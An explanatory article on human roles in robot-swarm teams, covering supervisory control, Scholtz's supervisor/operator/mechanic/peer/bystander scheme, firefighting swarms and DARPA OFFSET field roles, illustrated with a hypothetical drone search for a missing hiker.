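# Operator roles in human-swarm teams: operator, supervisor or peer, and the movement between direct control and supervision

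## Robot swarms and the work they leave to people

A robot swarm is a group of robots whose joint behaviour arises mainly from each robot reacting to its neighbours and surroundings. A human-swarm team is one or more people and a swarm working towards the same mission. The people sometimes steer a single robot and sometimes set goals for the whole swarm and watch. Researchers have named these roles, most notably Jean Scholtz, who listed supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander. The work in each role depends on what the swarm can do by itself.

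### What makes a group of robots a swarm

Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, the first survey of the subject, distinguished swarms from other multi-robot systems by their lack of explicit plans. In other multi-robot systems, the robots have stated goals, form individual and group plans, and can take different roles. Three rescue robots, for example, might each search one floor of a building. In a swarm, each robot follows a local control law, a rule that determines its next movement from its own state and whatever is nearby, including other robots. No robot has a description of what the group is doing. A swarm robot could probably achieve little alone, but losing one has little effect on the swarm, and the same rules can run on a larger group.

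*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar distinction from research on human teams. Members of a team have defined roles and distinct skills, while members of a swarm are alike in expertise, role and responsibility. In a human-swarm team, therefore, the person and the swarm as a whole each have a role, but no individual robot needs its own.

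Flocking is the standard example. Craig Reynolds wanted to animate birds without scripting every path. SIGGRAPH's *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, a summary of his 1987 paper, explains that scripting them would be tedious and would almost certainly produce collisions. He gave each simulated bird three rules: keep clear of nearby birds, match their velocity, and stay close to them. The resulting flock looks centrally controlled but has no central controller. *Declarative vs Rule-based Control for Flocking Dynamics* (2017) points out that the rules do not state the formation as an objective.

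Real drones need very little more. In *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (2020), each drone $i$ estimates the relative position $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$ of every nearby drone $j$, of which there are $n_i$, and computes its velocity from a few terms. One pushes it away from its neighbours. Another pulls it towards them:

$$\mathbf{p}_i = \frac{c}{n_i} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \mathbf{r}_{ij}$$

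The pull $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the average displacement from the drone to its neighbours, multiplied by a gain $c$ that sets how strong it is. The remaining term looks different:

$$\mathbf{m}_i = g\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

It does not depend on the drone's neighbours. Here $g$ is another gain and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is a unit vector pointing towards a navigation goal. The flock can hold itself together, but a drone cannot work out the goal by looking at the flock, so somebody has to choose it. *Beyond Reynolds* (2020) describes a similar rule that Reynolds added, in which each bird moves towards a "migratory urge" location specified by the designer.

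The method works outside simulation. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) reported up to ten multicopters flying outdoors with no central processing, each computing its own course on board from data that nearby robots sent. In *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) flew 30 drones at 8 metres per second. The same research group later flew 100 drones as traffic rather than as a flock. In traffic, as Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) use the term in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, each drone has its own destination and coordinates with the others only to stay out of their way.

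A swarm's behaviour is hard to predict from the local rules its robots follow. Kolling and colleagues describe a model of animal groups with just three parameters, the radii within which an animal avoids, aligns with or approaches others. Depending on those radii and the starting positions, the model produces four quite different kinds of group movement. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) used ten runs of 300 seconds for every pair of alignment and attraction strengths to find out how ten simulated drones would behave. A person adjusting such a swarm in the middle of a mission has no time to run such tests.

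### Swarms with a centre

This unpredictability is one reason many systems called "swarms" are not fully swarms. Schranz, Umlauft and colleagues (2020), in *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, found that industrial projects often borrow pieces of swarm algorithms and run them under central control. They attribute this to the difficulty of proving that emergent behaviour is fit for use, communication networks built around a central point, and the risk of testing a swarm in a working plant. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025) found no report of any commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm, but it is more accepting of central components. It argues that a swarm can use them where they help and still be distributed, and that insisting on swarms without them has held the field back.

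A military research programme provides an example of this mixture. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a fleet of 183 vehicles, 44 on the ground and 139 in the air. The team used different numbers of them on different shifts. One person, the swarm commander, loads a mission plan through a virtual-reality interface or issues tasks during the mission. If the commander does not pick the vehicles for a task, a central program called the dispatcher picks the nearest free ones with the right equipment. Surveying a building takes five aircraft, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each aircraft then plans its own path on board, using the positions of other vehicles, which the dispatcher relays.

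By the standard of Kolling and colleagues, much of this is an ordinary multi-robot team, with an explicit plan and assigned jobs. Only the way the vehicles find paths around one another is swarm-like. Barca (2026) writes in *A review of human swarm interaction* that keeping a person in the system probably requires some centralisation and some view of the whole swarm's state. This is a reason to expect such hybrids wherever people are involved.

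### Why people stay involved

In a hypothetical search, one person sits at a console while 40 drones look for a hiker missing in a forest. The drones spread out, avoid the trees and each other, and cover the ground without instructions. One returns an unclear heat image. The warm patch under the branches could be the hiker, a deer, or a rock warmed by the afternoon sun.

Kolling and colleagues gave three reasons for having a person involved. The person can notice and make up for the software's shortcomings, as with the heat image. The person may also have information that the swarm's sensors cannot supply, such as when the hiker's sister telephones to say that he meant to leave the path at the lake. Finally, the mission can change, perhaps because a second walker is missing or the light is fading, and someone then has to bring the swarm's behaviour back into line with what the searchers want.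 Barca repeats these reasons and adds that somebody has to be responsible for the decision when the swarm does something risky, such as flying low through branches above a person who may be injured.

Responsibility seems the most durable of these reasons. Better sensors and software would shrink the first two, and perhaps part of the third, but would not by themselves settle who is accountable. Barca also repeats a forecast from the 2015 survey that fully autonomous swarms in messy, changing places are not close, because robots lack human-like general intelligence. That forecast should carry little weight, because the field has changed so much since then. Barca also expects that people will still be needed, but for higher-level decisions as swarms improve, and this expectation does not depend on the 2015 forecast.

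### Supervisory control

The idea of a person overseeing machines that mostly run themselves is much older than robot swarms. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, took the term "supervisory control" from the management of staff. A supervisor gives staff general directions, and they turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense, the computer must also close the control loop itself, as drones do when they dodge trees on their own. It senses its surroundings, acts on them and responds to what it senses next, with only blanket authorisation from the person.

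Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, divided the supervisor's work into five functions. Planning means deciding what the automatic system should do, including any subgoals. In the forest, the person decides to search the valley before the ridge. Teaching, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing, means putting that plan into the computer. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments as it runs. Intervening means interrupting the operation to switch tasks or to deal with an emergency by hand. Learning means using experience to plan better next time, perhaps after finding in the first hour that the cameras give a poor view through wet pine.

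These functions run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner loop, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning feeds into planning more slowly still. Not all sources list five functions. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists six, with a separate step for discovering that the machine has failed or finished. An undated text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has a step for diagnosing problems instead.

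Sheridan, who originated the concept of supervisory control, explicitly includes taking manual control as a form of intervening. A supervisor who takes over one drone and flies it is therefore still exercising supervisory control as he defined it, even though direct control, meaning the command of an individual robot's movements or actions, looks like the opposite of supervision. Lack of trust can also lead a supervisor to take direct control. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that a supervisor who doubts the automatic system spends extra time checking its low-level workings and, beyond some point, prefers to do the task personally. This effect depends on the system's perceived reliability rather than its actual reliability.

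In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy had in mind power stations, aircraft and similar systems, in which one supervising computer passes commands down a hierarchy to many subordinate ones. This picture fits swarms badly in one respect, because swarm robots also influence each other. If an operator pulls one drone out of a flock, its neighbours may shift in response, so an intervention aimed at one machine can disturb several.

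### Awareness and workload

To supervise well, a person needs situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means for one's goals, and foreseeing what comes next. At the forest console, the first level is noticing the heat image among everything else on the screen. The second is realising that it lies beside the lake the hiker's sister mentioned. The third is foreseeing that the drone will have to turn back for a fresh battery in four minutes, before anyone could reach the spot on foot. A person can manage the first level and fail at the others, even when every dot on the display is accurate.

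Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and effort. Swarm size bears on it directly when the person deals with robots one at a time. Hussein and colleagues give a simple expression for the time this takes:

$$\text{time needed} = f(N) \times \text{interaction time}$$

Interaction time is the time one robot requires from the person, $N$ is the number of robots the person is dealing with, and in the simplest case $f(N)$ is $N$. If each drone over the forest needed 15 seconds of attention, one round of all 40 would take ten minutes. The aircraft that Brown and Adams describe could fly for 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so a person attending to such drones one at a time would reach each one once or twice before it had to land.

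Hussein and colleagues warn that too little work is also a problem, because a person with almost nothing to do can lose situation awareness and fail to notice when the automation goes wrong. Workload is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which relies on people's own ratings. It is suitable for analysing an experiment afterwards, but a system can't use it to detect that an operator is overloaded now. Researchers have tried using brain activity, heart rate and eye movements to do this, though heart rate also responds to physical activity.

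### Ability and permission

How much work a swarm leaves to people depends on both its automation and its autonomy. Automation, as Hussein and colleagues use the word, is the capacity to perform a task, while autonomy is the freedom to make decisions. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, and Barca switches between "level of autonomy" and "level of automation" within one paragraph. The distinction is useful because a swarm can have a lot of one and little of the other.

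Suppose the forest drones' software recognises people well on open ground but badly under trees. If the drones may discard unclear images without checking with a person, they have more autonomy than their automation can support, and one of them could pass over the hiker without anybody knowing. According to Hussein and colleagues, autonomy is dangerous when the automation falls short in this way. The opposite mismatch is safer but tiresome. If the software could sort the images well but must refer every one to the console, it fills the screen with questions and distracts the person from the rest of the search.

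In the invented case the drone has asked, and the person has to do something about the warm patch. The possibilities include:

- waiting, in the hope that another drone will pass over the same spot and get a better image;
- telling the drone to look again from lower down, and leaving the route to its software;
- taking the controls and flying it under the branches by hand;
- changing the camera's settings, or calling the drone back in case the camera is faulty;
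- giving that part of the forest a higher priority, so that more of the swarm moves there;
- sending the coordinates to a rescue party on foot and keeping the drone overhead to guide them;
- changing the permissions, so that any drone with an unclear image goes down for a second look without asking.

The person may well do several of these within a minute or two. Flying one drone by hand might give the closest look at that patch of ground, but meanwhile nobody is watching the other 39.

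## Scholtz's five roles: supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander

Each choice open to the person at the forest console changes something different. Giving one part of the forest a higher priority changes the search plan. Flying a drone under the branches changes only that drone's path, and calling it back because its camera may be faulty gives someone else a repair to do. Jean Scholtz, a usability researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorted people's work with robots into roles based on such differences. For each role, she asked what the person may change and what they need to know to change it well.

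### From three roles to five

Scholtz's *Human-Robot Interactions* (2002) named three roles: supervisor, operator and peer. By August 2002 she had expanded these to five in a workshop paper, *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems*. She divided the original operator role between an operator, who deals with the robot's software and controls, and a mechanic, who deals with its physical parts. She also divided peers into teammates, who work with the robot, and bystanders, who only share its surroundings. Her 2003 paper, *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, describes more fully what each role may do. Later papers often date the five roles to 2002, which is correct only for the workshop paper.

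The usual list of five roles has "peer" where Scholtz's split has "teammate". Both words here mean a person who works beside the robots and gives them commands within goals set by the supervisor. The workshop paper's first list mistakenly ends with "teammate, and peer", although the text goes on to describe a teammate and a bystander. "Mechanic" has also changed its meaning. Yanco and Drury's *A Taxonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, also from 2002, reports Scholtz's three original roles as supervisory, peer to peer and mechanic. The mechanic in that paper steers the robot from a distance, which is the job Scholtz gives to the operator.

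Scholtz meant the five roles for people, but *Problem Domains in HRI*, part of the online version of Goodrich and Schultz's survey of human-robot interaction, introduces them as roles that robots can assume. This hardly matters for the peer role, which is mutual, but it reverses the meaning of supervisor, since a robot supervisor would be overseeing people.

### Stages of action

Scholtz took her method from Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who described the use of a machine as a cycle of seven stages. If the person at the forest console takes over the drone that found the warm patch, the cycle might go like this:

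1. Forming a goal: find out whether the patch is the hiker.
2. Forming an intention: get a clearer view of the ground under the branches.
3. Specifying an action: go down through the gap on the east side.
4. Executing the action: push the stick.
5. Perceiving the result: a pale shape appears on the screen.
6. Interpreting it: the shape is a rucksack.
7. Evaluating it: a rucksack is not a hiker, but he may be close by, so the drone should search around it.

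In the 2003 paper Scholtz reduced these stages to goals, intentions, actions, perception and evaluation, and asked at which stages each role may act. The question arises because a robot with some autonomy can choose and carry out its own actions, so a person overseeing it may spend most of a shift perceiving and evaluating. Scholtz also pointed out that research on ordinary computers usually assumes one user and one machine, whereas a supervisor might oversee a robot while a teammate works with it.

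Yanco and Drury measured people's involvement differently, by the percentage of time a robot works alone and the percentage a person has to control it, which add up to 100. For example, they scored a robotic wheelchair that avoids obstacles and keeps to the centre of its path while its user chooses the direction as 75% autonomy and 25% intervention. This is a useful measure of how much of a person's time a robot takes up, but it leaves out what the person is doing. Someone who spends a quarter of an hour redrawing the search area could get the same score as someone who spends it steering a robot with a joystick, although they have different roles in Scholtz's scheme.

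The roles also differ in authority: under Scholtz's rule, only the supervisor may change the goals and longer-term intentions. A teammate can adjust what a robot does as the situation develops, but according to the workshop paper, those adjustments should not change the nature of the plan or mission. The rule fits what each person is likely to know. A supervisor follows the whole mission, while an operator struggling with one robot, or a teammate walking beside it, may not know that someone elsewhere is relying on the plan staying as it is.

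Letting only the supervisor set new goals is a decision about how to organise a team, and Scholtz did not derive it from watching teams at work. The drawback is that if the supervisor's radio link fails, nobody still in contact with the robots has the authority to give them a new goal.

### The work in each role

For the supervisor, Scholtz's comparison was a driving coach sitting beside a student. As the student improves, the coach can pay less attention and speak up only when trouble seems likely, except that the supervisor of a robot is usually somewhere else. Scholtz and Bahrami, in *Human-Robot Interaction*, added that a supervisor whose robot needs help can either assign an operator to it or help it directly. To notice that it needs help at all, the supervisor must know the area, the changing conditions in it and the progress of the task. For a robot driving through a city, Scholtz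 sorted this information into four kinds:

- things that rarely change, such as junctions and stop signs;
- things that do, such as traffic, pedestrians and the colour of a light;
- the state of the vehicle, including its speed and fuel;
- the state of the task, such as the distance left to the destination.

The operator works "inside" the robot, in Scholtz's phrase. They adjust the settings of its control software to correct abnormal behaviour, replace one behaviour with a more suitable one, or steer the robot remotely. Scholtz and Bahrami also included setting waypoints and reprogramming the robot on the spot when something unforeseen happens. An operator therefore needs to know what mode the robot is in, whether its sensors are working and what obstacles are close to it. Sheridan counted taking manual control as part of supervisory control, but in Scholtz's scheme a supervisor who does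 so is temporarily acting as an operator.

A mechanic adjusts hardware, for example a camera that has come loose. The mechanic also has to interact with the robot, because checking whether the repair worked means giving the robot something to do and watching it. Scholtz and Bahrami suggested that logs of the robot's past behaviour would help.

A peer gives the robot commands about how to carry out the current task. Peers often have no screen and use speech and gestures, so the robot must signal that it has understood a command and can carry it out. Yanco and Drury, summarising Scholtz, add that the peer should know the robot's status, what it can do, what other interactions it is engaged in, and its "world model", its internal picture of its surroundings. This picture may be wrong, so a robot that has not detected a ditch may accept a command to cross it.

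Open Roboethics' *A Short Glossary of Terms and Concepts in Human-Robot Interaction and Robotics*, written for a 2015 workshop, reproduces Scholtz's explanation that the word "peer" does not make humans and robots equivalent. Each contributes what it is good at, and a person, either the team member or the supervisor, keeps final control. The word describes how closely the two work together and has little to do with rank.

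Bystanders have no training and no task involving the robot, but they have to share a space with it. Scholtz and Bahrami gave the example of a driver whose lane is closing for roadworks and who notices that the car in the next lane has nobody at the wheel. There should be room to merge in front of the driverless car, but the driver has to guess how it will behave before deciding whether to merge. Bystanders can affect a robot, at least by getting in its way, so Scholtz allowed them a small subset of the possible actions but no access to the robot's goals or intentions.

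| Role | What the person may change | Usual place | Skill | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Goals, longer-term intentions and actions | Remote, with a special display | Understands the mission and what the robots can do | Overview of the area, conditions, task progress, problems |
| Operator | The robot's actions, settings and software | Remote or nearby, with a special display | Skilled in controlling the robot | Mode, state of sensors, nearby obstacles |
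| Mechanic | Physical parts | At the robot, with a special display | Able to repair hardware and test the repair | Logs of past behaviour, effect of the repair |
| Peer | Actions within the existing plan | Usually beside the robot, perhaps with no display | Knows the shared task | Robot's status and abilities, confirmation of commands |
| Bystander | A few actions, such as making the robot stop | In the same space, with no display | No training | What the robot can do and is doing |

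The places in the table are tendencies. Scholtz and Bahrami noted that people can carry out some roles remotely or on the spot, and Scholtz called the boundaries between roles fuzzy.

### A visit to a care home

Scholtz and Bahrami described a visit to an aunt in a home for elderly people. Her memory is poor, and she can't recall how to make her robot dog do some of its tricks, so she asks her visitor for help. The visitor has never seen the dog and has no manual, so he or she can only try things and see what happens.

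A care home with working robots would also need the other roles. Suppose that several robots carry meals and help staff to lift residents. The supervisor watches all of them from an office and decides that breakfast on the upper floor comes before laundry. A nurse who tells a robot to hold still while the two of them lift a resident is its peer. If the robot then stops in a doorway, an operator has to drive it out by hand, and a mechanic may have to replace the wheel sensor that caused the problem. A visitor coming down the corridor is a bystander and wants to know whether the robot is about to move.

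Under the authority rule, the nurse could tell the robot to wait, because that is part of lifting a resident safely. She would have to ask the office if she wanted it to leave breakfast and spend the morning on her ward. This is tolerable when the office answers at once, but much less so at seven in the morning, with one supervisor on duty.

Scholtz and Bahrami tested the dog part of the story with Sony's AIBO, a robot dog that responds to voice commands, buttons and the sight of a pink ball. Their 20 participants were students on a summer research programme at NIST. When asked beforehand how they might interact with the dog, only two thought of all three methods, and three thought of none. Each student then played with it for ten minutes. For some students, the robot walked and sat like a real dog, while for others it talked and danced. Within both groups, some robots responded the same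 way every time and others gave random responses.

The students with the dancing dogs seemed more frustrated and kept trying commands such as "sit" and "fetch". Those with random dogs were reluctant to call the behaviour random, and some participants blamed themselves for failing to work it out. The comparison is weak because there were only five students for each kind of dog, and Scholtz and Bahrami presented the experiment as a trial of their method. Still, the self-blame suggests that people who cannot predict a robot may assume there is a pattern they have missed.

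### The standing of the scheme

Most of the information in the table is Scholtz and Bahrami's hypothesis about what people would need. The workshop paper describes how Scholtz planned to test the supervisor's part of it. A person would watch a simulated drive until the simulation froze and the screen went blank, then answer questions about what was happening, such as whether there was a car close behind. Wrong answers would point to information that the display had failed to get across. She had reason to start with whether people perceived the information, because an earlier study of pilots had traced 76% of their errors in situation awareness to problems in perceiving what they needed to know. The study was still only a plan, so she had no results to report.

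Scholtz's vocabulary spread anyway. The Open Roboethics glossary treats her definitions as standard terms, though it leaves out the mechanic. The survey by Goodrich and Schultz uses the five roles to classify fields of application, from search and rescue to space exploration, and adds two more roles. *Conceptual Design Document for Human-Robot Swarm Interaction Schemes Analysis and Specification* (Tanoto, Witkowski and colleagues, 2007) reports that Yanco and Drury included "interaction roles" among the eleven categories of an expanded classification. This uptake makes the scheme a good common language, but it adds no evidence that operators and supervisors need different information.

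Scholtz also built the scheme around mobile ground robots, such as those that drive through a city or that somebody has to steer into a building. She knew that one person might have to deal with many of them, and she listed as an open question whether a way of interacting would still work with several robots. But each robot in her account has its own mode, sensors and plan, and a person can find the one that is behaving wrongly and correct it.

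### The five roles in the forest

Much of the forest search fits the scheme easily. The person who sends more drones towards the lake after the hiker's sister telephones is the supervisor, because they are changing the plan. Someone who takes the stick to fly one drone under the branches is an operator, and someone who wipes condensation off a lens between flights is a mechanic. Other walkers in the forest are bystanders. The missing hiker is also a bystander, though the label fits him awkwardly because the operation is for his benefit. He has no display and no training, but if a drone comes down through the branches towards him, he needs to know that it is part of the search and that he should wave.

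Some of the choices are harder to assign to a role. Telling the drone to look again from lower down, while leaving the route to its software, is the kind of command Scholtz assigned to peers, because it adjusts the work within the existing plan. But the person giving it sits at a console far from the drone. Allowing every drone to take a second look without asking is even harder to classify, because it changes a behaviour in the software, as an operator would, but also changes how the swarm divides its effort between new ground and ground already searched, which seems to be part of the supervisor's role.

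### Working "inside" a swarm

The word "inside" is harder to apply to a swarm. Suppose the drones keep bunching over the lake and leave the ridge uncovered. An operator might examine all 40 and find that each has working sensors, is in the correct mode and is following its rule exactly. The bunching comes from the way the drones react to one another, so there is no single drone to open up and repair.

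The operator could still take over one drone and fly it to the ridge, but the others would go on bunching.

Changing the rule on every drone is a deeper intervention. The flocking rule described earlier has a gain, $c$, that sets how strongly the drones pull together, and lowering it everywhere might spread them out. Here "inside" means inside the program that the robots share. Kolling and colleagues describe Proto, a programming language in which a person builds a swarm's behaviour from simple ready-made ones and every robot runs the same program. Researchers used it with 40 real robots on basic tasks such as gathering and dispersing. An operator with a tool like this can change the entire search at once, which is far more reach than one who repairs a single ground robot has, but the result is hard to predict from the rule.

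A person can also leave the rule alone and give the robots something different to react to. Kolling and colleagues mention work in which a person controls a few special members of a simulated swarm, leaders and predators, to make the group turn or change from one pattern of movement to another. Steering individuals is operator's work by any definition, but here the person does it to move the rest of the swarm.

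In the last two cases, the operator changes what the whole swarm does by adjusting settings or movements. On a single ground robot, Scholtz's authority rule can separate such adjustments from changes to the mission fairly well, because adjusting the steering does not usually alter the mission. In the forest, however, lowering $c$ might make the drones cover the ridge but lose the close spacing they needed over the lake. An operator could easily change the search plan this way without intending to, and without the supervisor knowing.

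The information the operator needs also changes. Modes, sensors and nearby obstacles still matter, but they will not explain the bunching. To understand it, the operator would need to see the spacing between drones, which drones are reacting to which, and how the pattern has developed over the past few minutes. The mechanic's work probably becomes less urgent, because a swarm can spare a drone and the repair can usually wait until the search is over.

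### The peer of a swarm

Scholtz wrote that a teammate relates to a robot as people in a team relate to each other. It is hard to see what this could mean with 40 drones, because no drone has a separate job that a person could share, and nobody could keep up a working relationship with each one.

*Final Report for the DARPA/NSF Interdisciplinary Study on Human–Robot Interaction*, an early work by Burke, Murphy, Scholtz and two colleagues, describes a human role in robot fleets and swarms that Scholtz's own terms would class as supervisor. This person gives the robots a task, leaves them to it and receives an alert when something goes wrong, possibly at a bad moment and with little grasp of the context. The report says the robots have a "near-peer relationship" with the human, a phrase that does not help much in describing this role.

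Firefighting offers a more convincing example of the peer role. The GUARDIANS project designed a robot swarm to go into burning warehouses with firefighters. Penders, Alboul and colleagues (2011) explain in *A robot swarm assisting a human fire-fighter* that these buildings are large and that dense smoke makes it very hard to see. According to Tanoto and colleagues, firefighters have at most 20 minutes to enter, search and get out. Heavy gloves dull their sense of touch, and the noise of their breathing apparatus makes it hard to hear. A firefighter in these conditions can't operate a console, and the robots' cameras could not make out hand signals through the smoke.

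The project's solution was to have the robots react to the firefighter. Gancet (2010), in *Human Swarm Interactions Requirements*, describes the firefighter as an "exceptional swarm member" with more autonomy, skill and authority than the others. The robots would track the person's movements with ultrasonic and infrared sensors and adapt their own. Penders, Alboul and colleagues (2009), in *Guardians Final Report Part 1 (draft)*, describe swarming algorithms with which the robots react to people and follow them without any communication, so the firefighter leads the group by walking.

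A small change to the flocking rule shows how this could work. It is a simplified illustration and not the project's own algorithm. Let $\mathbf{r}_{ih}$ be the position of a person $h$ relative to robot $i$, and let $w$ be the weight the robot gives to that person:

$$\mathbf{p}_i = c\,\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \mathbf{r}_{ij} + w\,\mathbf{r}_{ih}}{n_i + w}$$

If $w$ is 1, the person counts as one more robot. If a robot has four neighbours and $w$ is 4, the person pulls on it as strongly as all four neighbours would if they were where the person is. A larger $w$ makes the person a more "exceptional" member. A separate term would still have to keep the robots out of the firefighter's way.

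The robots also influence the person. According to Gancet, the swarm would work out a direction from the firefighter's position, the obstacles and the destination, and show it with a row of lights in the helmet. Firefighters who tried prototypes strongly preferred a plain indication of which way to go over anything they had to interpret. They were also not supposed to worry about whether individual robots were working, and even two or three robots should be able to lead a person out. This fits Scholtz's idea of a peer rather well, because each side contributes something the other lacks and the person is busy with another job, though the firefighter's teammate here is the group of robots as a whole.

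The same firefighter can also be a bystander. Gancet describes times when people at the base station take direct control of the swarm for some task, and the firefighters on the spot can only watch. The robots have stopped responding to them, although their location and training haven't changed. A firefighter who has just been leading the robots would presumably want to know this at once, and the robots' movement may be the only clue. Research offers limited help with this problem. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) notes that recent work on collaboration between people and swarms has concentrated on technical capabilities, although some studies have looked at trust and at what a swarm's motion expresses.

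In the forest, a member of the rescue party on foot could be a peer of the same kind. As she walks towards the lake, the nearest drones follow her and search the ground on either side without being told to. But she may also be drawing them away from the ridge that the supervisor wanted covered. If the drones react to any warm, moving body, a passing walker with a dog could also draw them away. Scholtz's rule doesn't apply to either person, because it governs the commands that people may give and neither has given a command.

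GUARDIANS went further than the rule allows in one respect. Gancet's list of ways to interact includes an emergency button on the firefighter's gear that orders the swarm to stop its task and guide the team to the exit. Pressing it replaces searching with escape, although one could call this an action within the plan, since the team agreed on it before going in. The person who presses it is a peer in the smoke who has no time to ask a supervisor.

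## How swarm teams and aviation rules divide the roles

Scholtz divided the work mainly by what each person may change. The search team in the forest could also divide it by task, with one person flying while another studies the camera images, or by area, with one person taking the drones over the lake and another those over the ridge. The team could also name one person to be held responsible if a drone hurts somebody, no matter who was flying it. These divisions don't match Scholtz's, so one job title can cover several of her roles, and two people can share one of them.

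Even a single robot can need two people. According to *Teams*, another part of the online version of Goodrich and Schultz's survey, at least two people typically run an unmanned aircraft: a pilot, who navigates and controls it, and a payload operator, who manages its cameras and other sensors. Both would be operators in Scholtz's sense, since each adjusts the machine's actions or settings. The roboticist Robin Murphy argued that rescue robots also need at least two people. Field trials with mature equipment strongly supported her claim, but competitions with more ambitious, less mature technology supported it only partly.

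Researchers often ask how many robots one person can manage. *Teams* also describes the reverse question of how many people are needed to manage a given number of robots efficiently, if those people can hand robots to one another during the mission. The reverse question suits a swarm better because answering it involves designing how the people divide the work.

### Mentors and information consumers

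Goodrich and Schultz added the roles of mentor and information consumer to Scholtz's five. *Problem Domains in HRI* describes a mentor as a robot that teaches or leads a person, and an information consumer as a person who uses what a robot reports without controlling the robot, for example in reconnaissance. Putting both in a single list is awkward because only the second is a human role.

The information consumer role fills a gap. In the forest, the leader of the rescue party on foot might receive coordinates from the drones and never send them a command. Her work depends on the drones, so she isn't a bystander, but she doesn't direct them, so she isn't a peer in Scholtz's sense either. The mentor role is also relevant to swarms, because the GUARDIANS robots, which would show a firefighter the way out with lights in the helmet, come close to leading a person.

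In *A Taxonomy for Characterizing Modes of Interactions in Goal-driven, Human-robot Teams*, Parashar, Sanneman and colleagues (2020) placed all seven roles in a larger scheme with three layers. The first is the context, meaning the task, the team members and their surroundings. The second is what the team can arrange for itself, such as who has which role and whether to plan in advance or along the way. The third, which follows from the other two, is how much autonomy each member has and how detailed the information they receive should be.

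This scheme classes people's location, beside the robots or far away, as part of the surroundings and their roles as part of the team, so the two can vary separately. That helps describe the person at the forest console, who works where a supervisor would but acts as a peer when telling a drone to look again from lower down.

Parashar and colleagues also apply the level of autonomy to people. A robot operator with a full view of the area can work more independently than one with a partial view, who has to rely on teammates for information and instructions. Two people with the same title may therefore have quite different levels of autonomy.

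The taxonomy allows a team's hierarchy to be fixed or fluid, and its decisions to be made by one member, by several, or by a mixture of the two. It covers movement between roles in much less detail. Most of the observations Parashar and colleagues found came from settings where each person and robot kept one role throughout. They called for research on role changes and for a precise account of what someone must know in each role. Because the taxonomy classifies earlier work, it cannot show whether a fluid hierarchy performs better than a fixed one.

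### Five roles from the OFFSET field experiments

A more practical list of roles came from OFFSET, a programme on swarm tactics in cities run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. The fleet of 183 vehicles described earlier belonged to one OFFSET team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes RISE, a system built by another team, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman. Over five large field experiments, the people running RISE organised themselves into five roles, each with as much responsibility as, in the team's experience, one person could handle without becoming overloaded.

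The layers of the software help explain this division. People write the mission plan, which is the top layer. Below it are tactics, which direct groups of robots. An "overhead scan", for instance, divides an area into regions and sends aircraft to look at each. It does this by issuing "primitives", which are instructions to single robots, such as "move to this place while avoiding threats". Each robot carries out a primitive with its own algorithms for finding its position, planning a path and avoiding obstacles. A person starts a tactic by drawing a gesture on the display, and the software handles most of the lower layers.

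The five roles are:

- swarm commander, who sets the objectives, turns them into a plan and changes the plan as the mission goes on, but does not command the swarm directly;
- swarm operator, who turns the plan into tactics, enters them, passes on what the swarm finds and recommends what to do next;
- swarm health engineer, who watches the communications network and the condition of individual robots, and diagnoses and fixes faults remotely;
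- field operations officer, who organises deployment, recovery, maintenance, safety and the people on the ground;
- field support, who fetch the vehicles and prepare them to go out again.

*Teams* distinguishes between strategic, tactical and operational commands and raises the question of who has the authority to give each. In RISE, the swarm commander makes the strategic decisions and the swarm operator makes the tactical ones. The same job title can refer to different roles, even within one programme. In the OFFSET team that Brown and Adams describe, the swarm commander gives the fleet its tasks, which is the swarm operator's job in RISE.

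In the last field experiment, in November 2021, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Earlier research had found that one person could command between eight and twelve robots at a time. A measure called fan-out helps to explain the difference. It estimates how many similar, independent robots one person can manage:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

The neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far, and $IT$ is again the interaction time for one robot. If a robot can work alone for 105 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 8. If one 15-second command serves ten robots at once, the interaction time averages 1.5 seconds per robot and the fan-out rises to 71. These numbers are invented, and robots that carry out a tactic together are not really independent, but the example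 shows why commanding groups can raise the fan-out so much.

The ratio of 174 vehicles to one person counts only the person giving the commands. Someone else was watching the network, and others were changing batteries and collecting vehicles. The ratio measures how many vehicles one person can command, not how many people the swarm needs.

### Handing one robot to a colleague

The swarm operator in RISE normally commands the swarm as a unit. When a single robot needs separate commands, the swarm operator may ask the health engineer for support. Taranta and colleagues do not say whether the engineer then gives the commands or helps the swarm operator give them. Either way, the swarm operator does not have to stop attending to the swarm and handle the robot alone.

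If the engineer takes over completely, nobody has to change roles. In the forest example, the person at the console could hand the drone to a colleague at the next console and keep watching the other 39. The colleague might even be the better choice, because they have spent the past hour looking at the drones' batteries, sensors and radio links.

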